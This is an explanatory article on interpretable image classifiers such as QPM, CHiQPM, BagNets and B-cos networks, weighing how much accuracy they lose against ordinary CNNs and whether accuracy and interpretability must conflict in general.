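The Bronzed Cowbird and the Shiny Cowbird are both black birds, and bird guides tell them apart by the Bronzed Cowbird's red eye. In one QPM, the two species share four features. The fifth feature of the Bronzed Cowbird responds to the red eye. With invented activations, the scores might look like this:

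| Photograph of a Bronzed Cowbird | Sum of the four shared features | Red-eye feature | Shiny Cowbird's fifth feature | Bronzed score | Shiny score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eye visible | 8.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| Eye hidden | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 |

The shared features add the same amount to both scores, so the model can tell the two species apart only by their fifth features. A user can therefore predict that it will have trouble when the eye is hidden, and Norrenbrock and colleagues show photographs in which it does. Similarly, an ImageNet model that separated Dobermans from Rottweilers only by features of the head confused them when the head was out of view. A user could not have predicted this from a heat map of a single photograph.

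Few pairs of classes in a QPM differ by only one feature. CHiQPM, a later version from the same group, requires the optimisation program to produce more such pairs, chosen from classes that are already similar in the original network. It also applies a ReLU to the final features, so that no feature can lower a class's score, and trains for longer in the third stage.

### How much accuracy is lost?

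Norrenbrock and colleagues compared CHiQPM with an ordinary ResNet-50 and other interpretable models built on the same backbone:

| Model | Birds | Cars | ImageNet | Features used for birds | Features per bird species |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| glm-saga | 78.0% | 86.8% | 58.0% | 809 | 5 |
| PIP-Net | 82.0% | 86.5% | – | 731 | 12 |
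| ProtoPool | 79.4% | 87.5% | – | 202 | 202 |
| SLDD-Model | 84.5% | 91.1% | 72.7% | 50 | 5 |
| Q-SENN | 84.7% | 91.5% | 74.3% | 50 | 5 |
| QPM | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% | 50 | 5 |
| CHiQPM | 85.3% | 91.9% | 75.3% | 50 | 5 |

Glm-saga fits a sparse final layer to a trained network without changing the network's features. SLDD-Model and Q-SENN are earlier designs by some of the same researchers. PIP-Net and ProtoPool are prototype networks and have no ImageNet results here.

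CHiQPM loses 1.3 points of accuracy on birds, 0.2 on cars and 0.8 on ImageNet. The ImageNet result matters most because the dataset's 1,000 classes range from dogs to digital clocks and few interpretable designs have been tested on it. On its 50,000 test images, a loss of 0.8 points means about 400 fewer correct classifications, which is too many to be explained by the choice of images but few enough that many users would not notice.

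The loss of accuracy on ImageNet may be somewhat larger than the table shows. The researchers trained CHiQPM for another 70 passes through the images but used the ordinary network without further training, which might have improved it too. They also started from an older set of published weights, because the features in the newer default set were already too specific to single classes. The table therefore does not show how much accuracy the method would lose on a network trained the newer way.

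In the bird comparison, all the models used photographs cropped to the bird. Without cropping, the ordinary network scored 84.2% and QPM 82.9%, a gap of 1.3 points compared with 1.5 on the cropped photographs. The figure for ProtoPool here may be too low, since Norrenbrock and colleagues could not reproduce its published results.

### Why fine-tuning makes the difference

Glm-saga and CHiQPM both use about five features per class, but on ImageNet glm-saga loses 18.1 points of accuracy and CHiQPM loses 0.8. The main reason is that glm-saga cannot change the features it is given. An ordinary network learns its features with a final layer that can combine all of them, so the evidence for one property may be spread over many features.

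Take two features of an ordinary network:

- A = ½ (red eye) + ½ (black wings)
- B = ½ (red eye) − ½ (black wings)

A final layer that can use both A and B recovers the red eye exactly, as A + B. A layer restricted to one of them can't separate the eye from the wings. If training can still change the convolutional layers, it can make A respond only to the red eye, and the final layer then needs only A.

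SLDD-Model also chooses its features with glm-saga but then fine-tunes them, so it gives a rough measure of how much fine-tuning helps. Its ImageNet accuracy is 72.7%, which recovers 14.7 of the 18.1 points with 50 features in total instead of 1,627. QPM's better selection and assignment add 1.5 points, and CHiQPM's changes add another 1.1.

The features change in the process but remain similar to their earlier versions, with an average correlation of 0.86 in QPM and 0.78 in CHiQPM. Allowing more features per class adds little accuracy. With ten instead of five, QPM improved by 0.6 points on birds and 0.3 points on both cars and ImageNet.

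### When the background misleads

Restricting a CNN to named concepts can also improve its accuracy. Koh and colleagues cut the CUB birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species always appeared against the same kind of background, such as a forest path, but they shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary CNN, which had learned to rely on the background, classified only 37.3% of the test birds correctly, compared with 51.8% for the joint concept model.

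Koh and colleagues explain that several species share each concept, so a concept appears against several backgrounds in training and no single background predicts it. The same may be true of QPM's shared features. In a separate test on these images, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 33.8% and QPM 64.7%. When Norrenbrock and colleagues set the optimisation program to favour features near the centre of the image, QPM reached 68.9%. Glm-saga scored only 35.6%, so using few features is not enough if those features already depend on the background.

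The shortcut in this artificial test is far stronger than most real ones. But the test shows that a model that is a point or two less accurate on ordinary test images can be much more accurate when conditions change.

### Do the features mean one thing?

Five numbers explain a decision only if people know what the numbers represent. Norrenbrock and colleagues report two relevant measures. Contrastiveness is high if a feature is usually either clearly on or clearly off. Structural grounding is high if the bird species that people describe in the most similar terms also have similar features in the model.

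| Model | Contrastiveness, birds | Contrastiveness, cars | Contrastiveness, ImageNet | Structural grounding, birds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 74.4 | 75.1 | 71.6 | 34.0 |
| glm-saga | 74.0 | 74.5 | 71.7 | 2.5 |
| PIP-Net | 99.5 | 99.5 | – | 6.7 |
| ProtoPool | 76.7 | 78.9 | – | 13.9 |
| SLDD-Model | 87.2 | 89.7 | 93.4 | 29.2 |
| Q-SENN | 93.0 | 94.2 | 92.6 | 23.4 |
| QPM | 96.0 | 97.7 | 89.3 | 47.9 |
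| CHiQPM | 99.9 | 100 | 99.9 | 75.0 |

CHiQPM does best on both measures, but its lead in structural grounding is partly due to its design, which forces similar classes to share features. Neither measure tests whether a person can say what a feature detects. The researchers did not run a study with people, and they note that some features may pick up patterns that nobody has named. On ImageNet, a feature's heat map did not always seem to mark the region the feature was responding to.

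The red-eye feature was polysemantic. For the two cowbirds, its activation rose by almost four times its average when the bird had a red eye. Across all species, that sensitivity disappeared because the feature also responded to other things in birds unlike cowbirds. Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest that QPM's features have one meaning among similar classes and several overall, but they offer this example only as anecdotal evidence.

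*MonoQPM* addresses this problem by splitting such features after training. For each feature, Norrenbrock and colleagues took the training images of its assigned classes and recorded which parts of the network's earlier layers were active. They reduced each record to a single number and looked for clusters. Each cluster became a separate concept, assigned only to the classes whose images fell into it. They found an average of 2.6 concepts per feature on birds and 4.9 on ImageNet, where each feature is assigned to about 100 classes.

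As a check, they trained QPMs on birds and cars together, which produced features shared by both. The method separated the bird classes from the car classes perfectly without labels for bird or car. But this is an easy case, and it doesn't show that the splits within birds match anything a person would recognise.

### A loss that top-1 accuracy misses

Splitting a feature leaves the model's top answer unchanged by design, but makes the lower-ranked answers more sensible. If one feature responds to both gulls' heads and car headlights, a photograph of a gull also raises the scores of some cars. After the split, it no longer does. With adaptive prediction sets, a form of conformal prediction that outputs sets of candidate labels, MonoQPM's sets were 66% as large as QPM's when both included the correct ImageNet label 88% of the time.

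In the same tests, QPM performed worse on ImageNet than its accuracy suggests. Its top-1 accuracy was only 1.9 points below the ordinary network's, but its log loss was 1.35 instead of 0.96. This means the typical (geometric mean) probability it assigned to the correct label was 0.26 instead of 0.38. Fuzziness, the sum of the plausibility scores that the conformal method assigns to the wrong labels, was 5.5 for the ordinary network, 20.5 for QPM and 16.5 for MonoQPM. Recalibration might narrow these gaps. On birds, MonoQPM's fuzziness was slightly lower than the ordinary network's, at 1.97 compared with 2.05.

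CHiQPM can also build prediction sets from its explanation, but these sets are much longer than standard ones when errors must be rare. It ranks the winning class's features by strength and includes the classes that share the strongest ones, so the set for an unclear photograph might be "black birds with this kind of neck". For 88% coverage on birds, the sets contain 1.22 species on average, compared with 1.16 for the simplest standard method applied to the same network. For 95% coverage, they contain 9.05, compared with 2.41.

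## How accurate are CNNs whose evidence can be added up region by region?

CHiQPM adds up only five numbers per class, but those numbers come from convolutional layers that are as hard to follow as any other CNN's. BagNets and B-cos networks change the convolutional layers so that each class score is an exact sum of contributions from parts of the photograph.

### Evidence from small patches

In a BagNet, each position in the last feature maps depends on only a small patch of the image, called its receptive field. One layer of 3×3 filters gives each position a receptive field 3 pixels wide, a second layer widens it to 5, and layers that shrink the maps make it grow faster. A 1×1 filter does not widen it. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) replaced most of the 3×3 filters in a ResNet-50 with 1×1 filters.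 This limited the receptive field to a width of 9, 17 or 33 pixels, depending on the version, in photographs 224 pixels wide.

A BagNet computes 2,048 features for each patch of this size, and a weighted sum of them gives the patch's evidence for each class. The class score is the average over all patches. Here is an invented example with four patches and two classes:

| Patch | Evidence for bicycle | Evidence for wheelbarrow | Contribution to the bicycle's lead |
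| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front wheel | 6 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Back wheel | 6 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Saddle | 5 | −1 | 1.50 |
| Grass | −1 | 3 | −1.00 |
| Class score (average) | 4 | 2 | 2.00 (total) |

Softmax turns the lead of 2 into a probability of 0.88 for "bicycle". The last column is the difference between the two classes' scores divided by the number of patches, and it shows that the saddle contributed most to the answer.

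Shuffling the patches would not change the scores, so a BagNet cannot represent how distant parts fit together. Four loose wheels would score 6 for "bicycle" and 3 for "wheelbarrow", making the probability of "bicycle" 0.95, higher than for the real bicycle. Brendel and Bethge make the same point with an image of five unconnected wheels. A BagNet can still detect an arrangement that fits inside one patch, such as an eye next to a beak.

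### The accuracy of BagNets

Brendel and Bethge report top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, which is 100% minus the top-5 error. The figures for AlexNet and VGG-11 come from OpenMixup's *Model Zoo of Supervised Learning*:

| Model | Top-5 accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Best models based on counts of local features, before deep learning | up to 75% |
| BagNet with 17-pixel patches | 80.5% |
| AlexNet | 83.0% |
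| BagNet with 33-pixel patches | 87.6% |
| VGG-11 | 88.9% |

The matched baseline for BagNets is an ordinary ResNet-50, which has a top-1 accuracy of 76.1%, compared with 68.8% for VGG-11. The patch limit therefore almost certainly lowers accuracy by more than the 1.3 points that separate the better BagNet from VGG-11. BagNets are also slower, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570 for ResNet-50, because they shrink their feature maps less.

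In exchange, a user can see which patches produced an answer. The BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. In one photograph, a BagNet mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple, and the patches that most supported that answer showed the green edges of sliced cucumber.

Brendel and Bethge simplified the explanation further by replacing each patch's evidence with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. Each class score then became the share of patches that counted as evidence for the class. With the best thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 points of the original.

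### Do ordinary CNNs work the same way?

If ordinary CNNs also rely mostly on small patches, a CNN designed to do so explicitly should be nearly as accurate. Brendel and Bethge tested VGG-16 on photographs scrambled to keep local textures but destroy the overall shape. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find many of the scrambled images much harder to recognise. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) reports that standard CNNs do badly on sketches that keep an object's shape but not its texture.

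They also covered several patches of an image, first one at a time and then all at once. In a BagNet, if the patches are far enough apart, the changes in a class score from covering each patch alone add up to the change from covering them all. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper and more accurate networks.

In a third test, the researchers covered the 100 small squares, about 13% of the image, that a heat map ranked highest, then measured the average probability that ResNet-50 gave to its leading class. The probability fell to 0.263 with heat maps from the 17-pixel BagNet, which were made without any access to ResNet-50. It fell only to 0.379 with DeepLIFT, the most effective of four methods that computed heat maps from ResNet-50 itself.

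VGG-16 works much like a BagNet, while deeper networks make more use of relationships between distant parts of an image. This may explain some of their extra accuracy, which a BagNet has to give up because it can't use those relationships.

### Where small patches are enough

The accuracy loss can disappear when the evidence is small and local. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a BagNet to find early diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, with a penalty that pushed most patches' evidence towards zero. The network classified 90.6% of 6,956 test images correctly, comparable to an ordinary ResNet-50. The early signs include tiny bulges in blood vessels, which probably fit inside a 33-pixel patch.

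Ophthalmologists had marked the signs of disease in 65 images, and 96% of the regions that the BagNet highlighted in those images contained a marked sign. Six ophthalmologists then graded images with and without the network's help. Djoumessi and colleagues report that highlighting these regions improved their accuracy on difficult cases and cut screening time by about a quarter. The study was small, and three of the six ophthalmologists were among its authors.

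Detecting other eye diseases may require evidence from a larger area of the image. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) added a transformer's attention mechanism to a BagNet, which improved both its classification and the precision of its highlighted regions. For grading the severity of age-related macular degeneration, however, a version with an ordinary ResNet backbone located the damage better than the BagNet version. Attention also lets distant patches influence one another, so the evidence shown at one place may come partly from elsewhere in the image.

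A BagNet can also solve a problem with ProtoPNet, whose evidence may lie partly outside the rectangle it shows the user. *This actually looks like that* (2024) uses a BagNet as the backbone of a prototype network, so nothing outside a 33×33-pixel patch can affect the match. The network detected drusen, fatty deposits under the retina, about as well as an ordinary ResNet-50.

### How B-cos networks work

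B-cos networks keep the wide receptive fields of ordinary CNNs and change the weighted sum instead. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replaced it with this calculation:

output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B − 1)

where x is the input, ŵ is the list of weights scaled to length 1, and ŵ · x is their usual weighted sum. The cosine measures how well the weights match the pattern of the input, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. B is a number that the engineer chooses, usually 2. With B = 1 the calculation is an ordinary weighted sum.

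Take an input of two pixels with values 3 and 4, which has length 5:

| Weights | Weighted sum | Cosine | Output with B = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 4.8 | 0.96 | 4.6 |
| 1 and 0 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 1.8 |

The output can never exceed the length of the input, and it reaches that limit only if the weights have the same pattern as the input. Training raises the score of the correct class, and a high score requires the weights in every layer to match the patterns that occur in images of that class. A larger B penalises poor matches more heavily.

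The calculation also gives exact contributions. In the second row, multiplying the weights by the cosine gives 0.768 and 0.576. Multiplying these by the pixel values gives 2.3 and 2.3, which add up to the output of 4.6. Every later layer also multiplies its inputs by weights that are fixed once the image is known, so all the layers together reduce to one weight per pixel value and class:

class score = Σᵢ Wᵢ(x) xᵢ

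The weights Wᵢ(x) differ from image to image. Black pixels have a value of zero and would otherwise add nothing to this sum, so B-cos networks receive each colour value v as both v and 1 − v.

As in Hein and colleagues' proof, an ordinary CNN with ReLUs also reduces to such a sum, plus a constant. But its weights usually make little sense to people, and the constant does not belong to any pixel. In some networks that Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, such constants, which B-cos CNNs leave out, made up most of the difference between the scores of the two leading classes. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the method to networks that process graphs, distinguishes the exactness of the sum from its interpretability, which it attributes to the alignment of weights with inputs.

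### The accuracy of B-cos networks

Böhle, Singh and colleagues compared B-cos networks with ordinary CNNs of the same architecture on ImageNet, using both a standard training schedule and a much longer one:

| Network | Training | Ordinary CNN | B-cos | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 76.1% | 75.9% | −0.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | Standard | 74.4% | 73.6% | −0.8 |
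| ResNet-152 | Standard | 78.3% | 76.6% | −1.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Long | 80.9% | 79.5% | −1.4 |
| ResNet-152 | Long | 82.3% | 80.2% | −2.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | Long | 82.5% | 77.5% | −5.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Long | 84.1% | 79.7% | −4.4 |

The loss is small for older networks and standard training, and largest for ConvNeXt, the newest design. Böhle and colleagues point out that other researchers had carefully tuned the long training schedule for ordinary ConvNeXts, and they expect similar tuning to help B-cos networks. They also found that the loss mostly disappears when the ordinary networks have no constants either. But someone content with an opaque network has no reason to remove the constants, so the differences in the table better measure the accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable one.

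Raising B makes a B-cos network more interpretable but less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a small B-cos network was 93.8% accurate with B = 1.25, 93.2% with B = 2 and 92.4% with B = 2.5, while its explanations got better at locating objects. In the 2022 study, the extra calculations made training and use up to 60% slower, though Böhle and colleagues expected better software to reduce this.

### Converting a trained network

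Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, avoided training from scratch. They took trained networks, set B to 2, removed the constants, and trained them further on ImageNet:

| Network | Original | B-cos from scratch, standard training | Converted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 68.7% | 71.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.6% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1% | 75.9% | 76.5% |
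| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 75.9% | 77.3% |

Three of the four converted networks are more accurate than the originals, but they had up to 90 extra passes through the training images, which might have improved the originals too. The fourth, a ResNet-50 with newer weights, lost 3.6 points. Even the B-cos ResNet-50 that had the long training from scratch reached only 79.5%, 1.4 points below the best ordinary ResNet-50.

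Arya and colleagues converted twelve networks, including transformers, into B-cos networks. Ten of them reached the accuracy of B-cos networks trained from scratch, about five times as fast on average. The other two, both large transformers, fell slightly short.

### Do the contributions point to the right place?

To test the explanations, Böhle and colleagues arranged nine photographs of different classes in a three-by-three grid. For each class, they measured the share of the positive contribution that came from the photograph of that class. Contributions spread evenly across the grid would score 11%. The B-cos ResNet-50 scored 90.2%, while Integrated Gradients applied to an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 26.9%. Grad-CAM also did well, but its maps are much coarser and explain only the last part of the network.

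Removing the constants raised the score on this test without reducing accuracy. When Arya and colleagues converted a ResNet-18 but kept its constants, it scored 47.2% on the test and classified 71.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Without the constants, it scored 87.6% and classified 71.5% correctly.

### What an exact sum leaves out

Some B-cos networks learned to take evidence for every class from the border of the photograph and to use the object as evidence against the wrong classes. Their explanations were exact, but they highlighted the border, which doesn't help someone understand why a network labelled a photograph "dog". Böhle and colleagues fixed this by changing the training targets so that training favoured positive evidence more strongly.

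A pixel's contribution also differs from the effect of removing it, because the weights depend on the whole image. In the two-pixel example with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, the second pixel contributes 2.3, but setting it to zero lowers the output by 2.7, from 4.6 to 1.9. In a BagNet, by contrast, covering one patch does not change the evidence from patches that do not overlap it.

For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with six values per pixel, each class score is the sum of 301,056 contributions, too many for anyone to check by hand. People therefore have to read the contributions as a picture, and they may draw the wrong conclusions from it. According to Baniecki and Biecek, researchers have assumed but "never comprehensively tested" that designs including BagNets and B-cos networks agree with human intuition and resist manipulation.

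Exact contributions allow a better comparison between similar classes. Subtracting the malamute's contributions from the husky's would show which pixels counted more towards one breed than the other, whereas two separate heat maps might both cover the whole dog. But if the difference lay around the eyes, the user would still not know whether their colour or their shape had mattered.

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) try to supply that missing step by inserting a sparse autoencoder into a B-cos network and making the later layers compute only with the features it separates. Each class score is then an exact sum of contributions from these features, and each feature's activation is an exact sum of contributions from pixels. In one photograph of a school bus, a feature for the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the score. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues describe the network's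 ImageNet accuracy as competitive, and people in their study found its features easier to interpret than those of earlier methods. The features come without names, so someone still has to look at the pixels that activate the "yellow" feature in many photographs and decide whether it detects yellow.

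## Is there a general reason for accuracy and interpretability to conflict?

In 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) included a chart in its call for research proposals on explainable AI. The chart plotted types of model by performance and explainability, with deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees near the other. Rudin objects that the chart was not based on data. Its axes have no units, and it is unclear which algorithms it compares on which data. Rudin adds that anyone can create a trade-off by removing parts of an accurate model, but nobody would analyse a real problem that way.

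Because of its faults, the chart is not evidence for or against a trade-off. B-cos networks and CHiQPM lose some accuracy on ImageNet, which could reflect a general rule or designs that need more work.

### A smaller choice of models

The simplest argument for a general trade-off needs no data. Suppose someone lists every model an engineer could build, then crosses out those that people cannot understand. Every model on the shorter list was also on the full one, so:

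lowest error among all models ≤ lowest error among interpretable models

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, start from this inequality. They assume only that someone can sort models into interpretable and not interpretable without looking at the training data, and they leave interpretability itself undefined. The test could be the depth of a decision tree, or whether people find the regions in a network's heat maps sensible.

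However, an engineer rarely gets the best model on either list. Training picks the model that best fits a limited number of examples, and this model may do badly on new ones. For example, birds of two species might have ten yes-or-no features, with every combination equally common. A red eye means species A and a dark eye means species B, but the reverse is true for birds with both a crest and a wing bar. The interpretable models can use only one feature. The full class consists of all lookup tables, which assign a species separately to each of the 1,024 combinations.

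The best one-feature rule uses eye colour and is right 75% of the time. The best lookup table is always right, but a table learned from examples has to guess for any combination it has not seen:

| Training examples | Accuracy of the eye-colour rule | Accuracy of the lookup table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 75% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 75% | almost 100% |

With 100 examples, the table covers only about 9% of the combinations, while the engineer almost certainly has enough data to pick eye colour as the best single feature. The table becomes more accurate than the rule at about 710 examples.

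Dziugaite and colleagues split a model's error into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class, and estimation error is the learned model's additional error. The eye-colour rule's 25% error is all approximation error, while the table's 45% error with 100 examples is all estimation error. Restricting the class can never reduce approximation error, but it can reduce estimation error by more than it increases approximation error. Insisting on interpretability can therefore lower accuracy, raise it or leave it unchanged.

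The benefit shrinks as data accumulate, because the full class's estimation error approaches zero. It may also be small if the full class contains a nearly perfect model. Estimation error usually shrinks in proportion to √(C/m), where C is the capacity of the class (roughly, how many examples it can fit whatever their labels) and m is the number of training examples. With a nearly perfect model in the class, it can shrink in proportion to C/m. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, and the interpretable class has a capacity of 25 and no nearly perfect model. Ignoring constants, its estimation error is √(25/10,000), or 5%. A full class with a capacity of 100 and a nearly perfect model has an estimation error of 100/10,000, or 1%, and its best model is also more accurate.

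A restriction can also make a good model harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules with three clauses, such as "species A if (red eye and crest) or (long bill and wing bar) or (black wings and short tail)". On a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can reliably learn such rules in this form. A fast algorithm can learn them if they are rewritten as a list of conditions that must all hold, each with one item from every clause, such as "red eye or long bill or black wings". But the list is harder to read, since this rule becomes eight conditions and one with five items in each clause would become 125. An engineer who insists on the short form may therefore end up with a less accurate model even though an accurate short one exists.

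The inequality applies to some interpretable CNNs but not to others. A QPM is essentially an ordinary ResNet-50 whose final weights must be zero or one, so the best possible QPM cannot beat the best possible ResNet-50. B-cos networks and ProtoPNets use calculations that an ordinary CNN does not, so they are not a subset of ordinary CNNs. The theory also assumes that test images come from the same source as training images, so it does not cover the birds on shuffled backgrounds, where QPM was almost twice as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-50.

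### Many models of nearly equal accuracy

According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), the trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable. Rudin expects that at least one often will be, because many datasets allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

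Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models in a class that satisfy

training error ≤ lowest training error in the class + θ

where θ is a small margin chosen by the user. The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of the class. If the best of 1,000 models has an error of 10%, θ is one percentage point, and 40 models have an error of 11% or less, the ratio is 4%.

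The larger this set, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Semenova and colleagues calculate how likely in an artificial case where the simple models are a random sample from a class of 100,000. They ask how many simple models there must be for a 99% chance that the best of them comes close to the best model in the whole class:

| Share of the class that is nearly as good as the best | Simple models needed |
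| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 5,156 |
| 1% | 526 |
| 5% | 104 |

In the second row, for instance, the chance that all 526 simple models fall outside the good 1% is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that interpretable models are not a random sample. They also prove a more realistic result, that a large Rashomon set contains several simple models if two conditions hold. Every good complex model must have a simple model close to it, and similar models must have similar errors. For images, however, the first condition assumes much of what is in dispute, because few people would believe in a trade-off if simple models could closely imitate every good CNN.

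They suggest a practical sign that the set is large, which is that many different algorithms perform about equally well on the data. Noise is another. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that anyone who suspects noise in a dataset should expect simpler models to do well on it. Predicting crime fits this description, since whether someone will be arrested again depends on much that no record contains. Rudin reports that COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, is no more accurate on data from Broward County, Florida, than three rules based on age, sex and previous offences:

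- Predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20.
- Predict one for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences.
- Predict one for anyone with more than three.

Photographs of birds probably contain less noise of this kind, because an expert can usually name the species from the picture. Different algorithms also perform very differently on images, as Rudin acknowledges. For both reasons, the argument is weaker for images than for criminal records.

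However, equally accurate CNNs can differ greatly in how easy they are to understand. When Bau and colleagues rotated the axes of an AlexNet layer, the layer lost most of its nameable units, but the network gave the same answers. This does not show that some equally accurate network is readable throughout.

The Rashomon ratio of a CNN is hard to measure. Semenova and colleagues warn that counting parameter settings can give a misleading size if different settings produce the same model. This happens often in CNNs, because reordering the filters in a layer, along with the weights that connect them to the next layer, doesn't change the output. Their own experiments used decision trees and polynomial equations on 52 datasets. In all 52, making the model class more complex first reduced the training error, then mainly reduced the share of good models.

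### Does inspection lead to better data?

Rudin also argues that interpretability can improve accuracy. Most comparisons of algorithms use a fixed dataset, but in practice engineers study a model's results, correct the data and train again. An engineer who can see how the model reaches its results should find more faults.

Rudin's main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets and accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance much more than switching algorithms did, and the most accurate models used a few meaningful features.

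Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, conclude that there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off when this whole process is considered. The New York project is limited evidence for this, because no second team spent the same time cleaning the data using a black box. Inspection can also be worthwhile when the model is opaque. For example, heat maps of an ordinary CNN led Selvaraju and colleagues to rebalance their photographs of doctors and nurses, which made the network more accurate.

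### The price of sparsity

Rudin and colleagues concede that there is "almost always a tradeoff of accuracy with sparsity", especially for extremely small models. A model is sparse if it uses few terms, such as branches of a tree or inputs to a weighted sum.

Some methods for building sparse models set the price openly. Rudin describes one that looks for the model with the lowest total of

share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules

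If λ is 0.01, the method adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1% of the training examples. A list of five rules with an error of 10% has a total of 0.15, so it beats a list of eight rules with an error of 8%, whose total is 0.16. By choosing this λ, the engineer has agreed to give up two percentage points of training accuracy for three fewer rules.

A sparse model can be less accurate because of the algorithm that built it rather than because it is sparse. Rudin and colleagues compare two decision trees for a standard test problem called Monk 2. CART, a classic algorithm from 1984, chooses one split at a time and never revises earlier ones. Its tree had 16 endpoints and a test accuracy of 69.4%. A newer algorithm that searches for the best tree as a whole produced one with nine endpoints and an accuracy of 73.2%. CART's error therefore came partly from its search, but someone who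 had tried only CART would have attributed it to decision trees in general.

The concession does not end the argument, because Rudin and colleagues do not equate sparsity with interpretability. They define an interpretable model as one that meets constraints chosen for its field to make it easier for people to understand. For photographs, they see no point in using only a few pixels and prefer networks that compare image parts with examples or separate concepts.

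This definition makes a trade-off easier to avoid, since some accurate model is more likely to meet a looser constraint. ProtoPNet qualifies even though its convolutional layers are as opaque as those of an ordinary CNN. Even so, ProtoPNet and concept bottleneck models were both less accurate on average than ordinary CNNs at classifying birds. Rudin and colleagues therefore go too far when they cite both among the methods that keep their accuracy "even on the most challenging of benchmark datasets".

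### From tables to pixels

Much of the evidence against a trade-off comes from tables in which each column has a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining gap can still be noticeable. Predictive power could mean improvement over guessing, for example. In that case, if guessing is right 50% of the time and the complex model is right 90% of the time, a simple model with nine-tenths of the improvement is right 86% of the time.

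*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 classification tasks from drug research. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were more accurate than the main transparent model, but by less than 5% on average. The paper also describes a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The study also found that the interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain than the black boxes.

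A much larger benchmark, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, January 2026), tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. On the 137 datasets where the task was predicting a number, the methods had a clear order, with Explainable Boosting Machines and symbolic regression the best and plain linear models among the worst. Explainable Boosting Machines add up a separate curve for each feature and can include pairs of features, while symbolic regression searches for a short equation. On the 79 datasets with two classes, Explainable Boosting Machines had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly. The other methods' results overlapped too much to rank them.

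The benchmark showed a trade-off among interpretable models. Adding squares and products of features to a linear model made it more accurate at predicting numbers, but gave people many more terms to read. The benchmark included no black boxes, so it cannot show whether interpretable models are as accurate as black boxes.

One result that fits the theory of Dziugaite and colleagues is that symbolic regression did very well on small datasets but less well relative to other methods on larger ones. Giving it more time to search did not help. Billa and colleagues think that its strong preference for short equations stopped it from capturing finer patterns. A restriction that helps prevent overfitting when data are scarce can therefore limit a model's accuracy when there is more data to learn from.

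A single pixel, unlike a column in such tables, means almost nothing on its own. A dark pixel may belong to a cat's pupil, a tyre or a shadow, depending on the pixels around it. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models, which sum a separate function of each input, do worse when the answer depends on combinations of many inputs. These models remain competitive on tables, but images are an extreme case of the data they handle badly.

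Searching for an accurate interpretable model is also harder with images. According to Rudin and colleagues, the best algorithms in 2021 for finding optimal decision trees could handle thousands of examples with tens of yes-or-no inputs in about ten minutes. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph has 150,528 inputs, each with many possible values.

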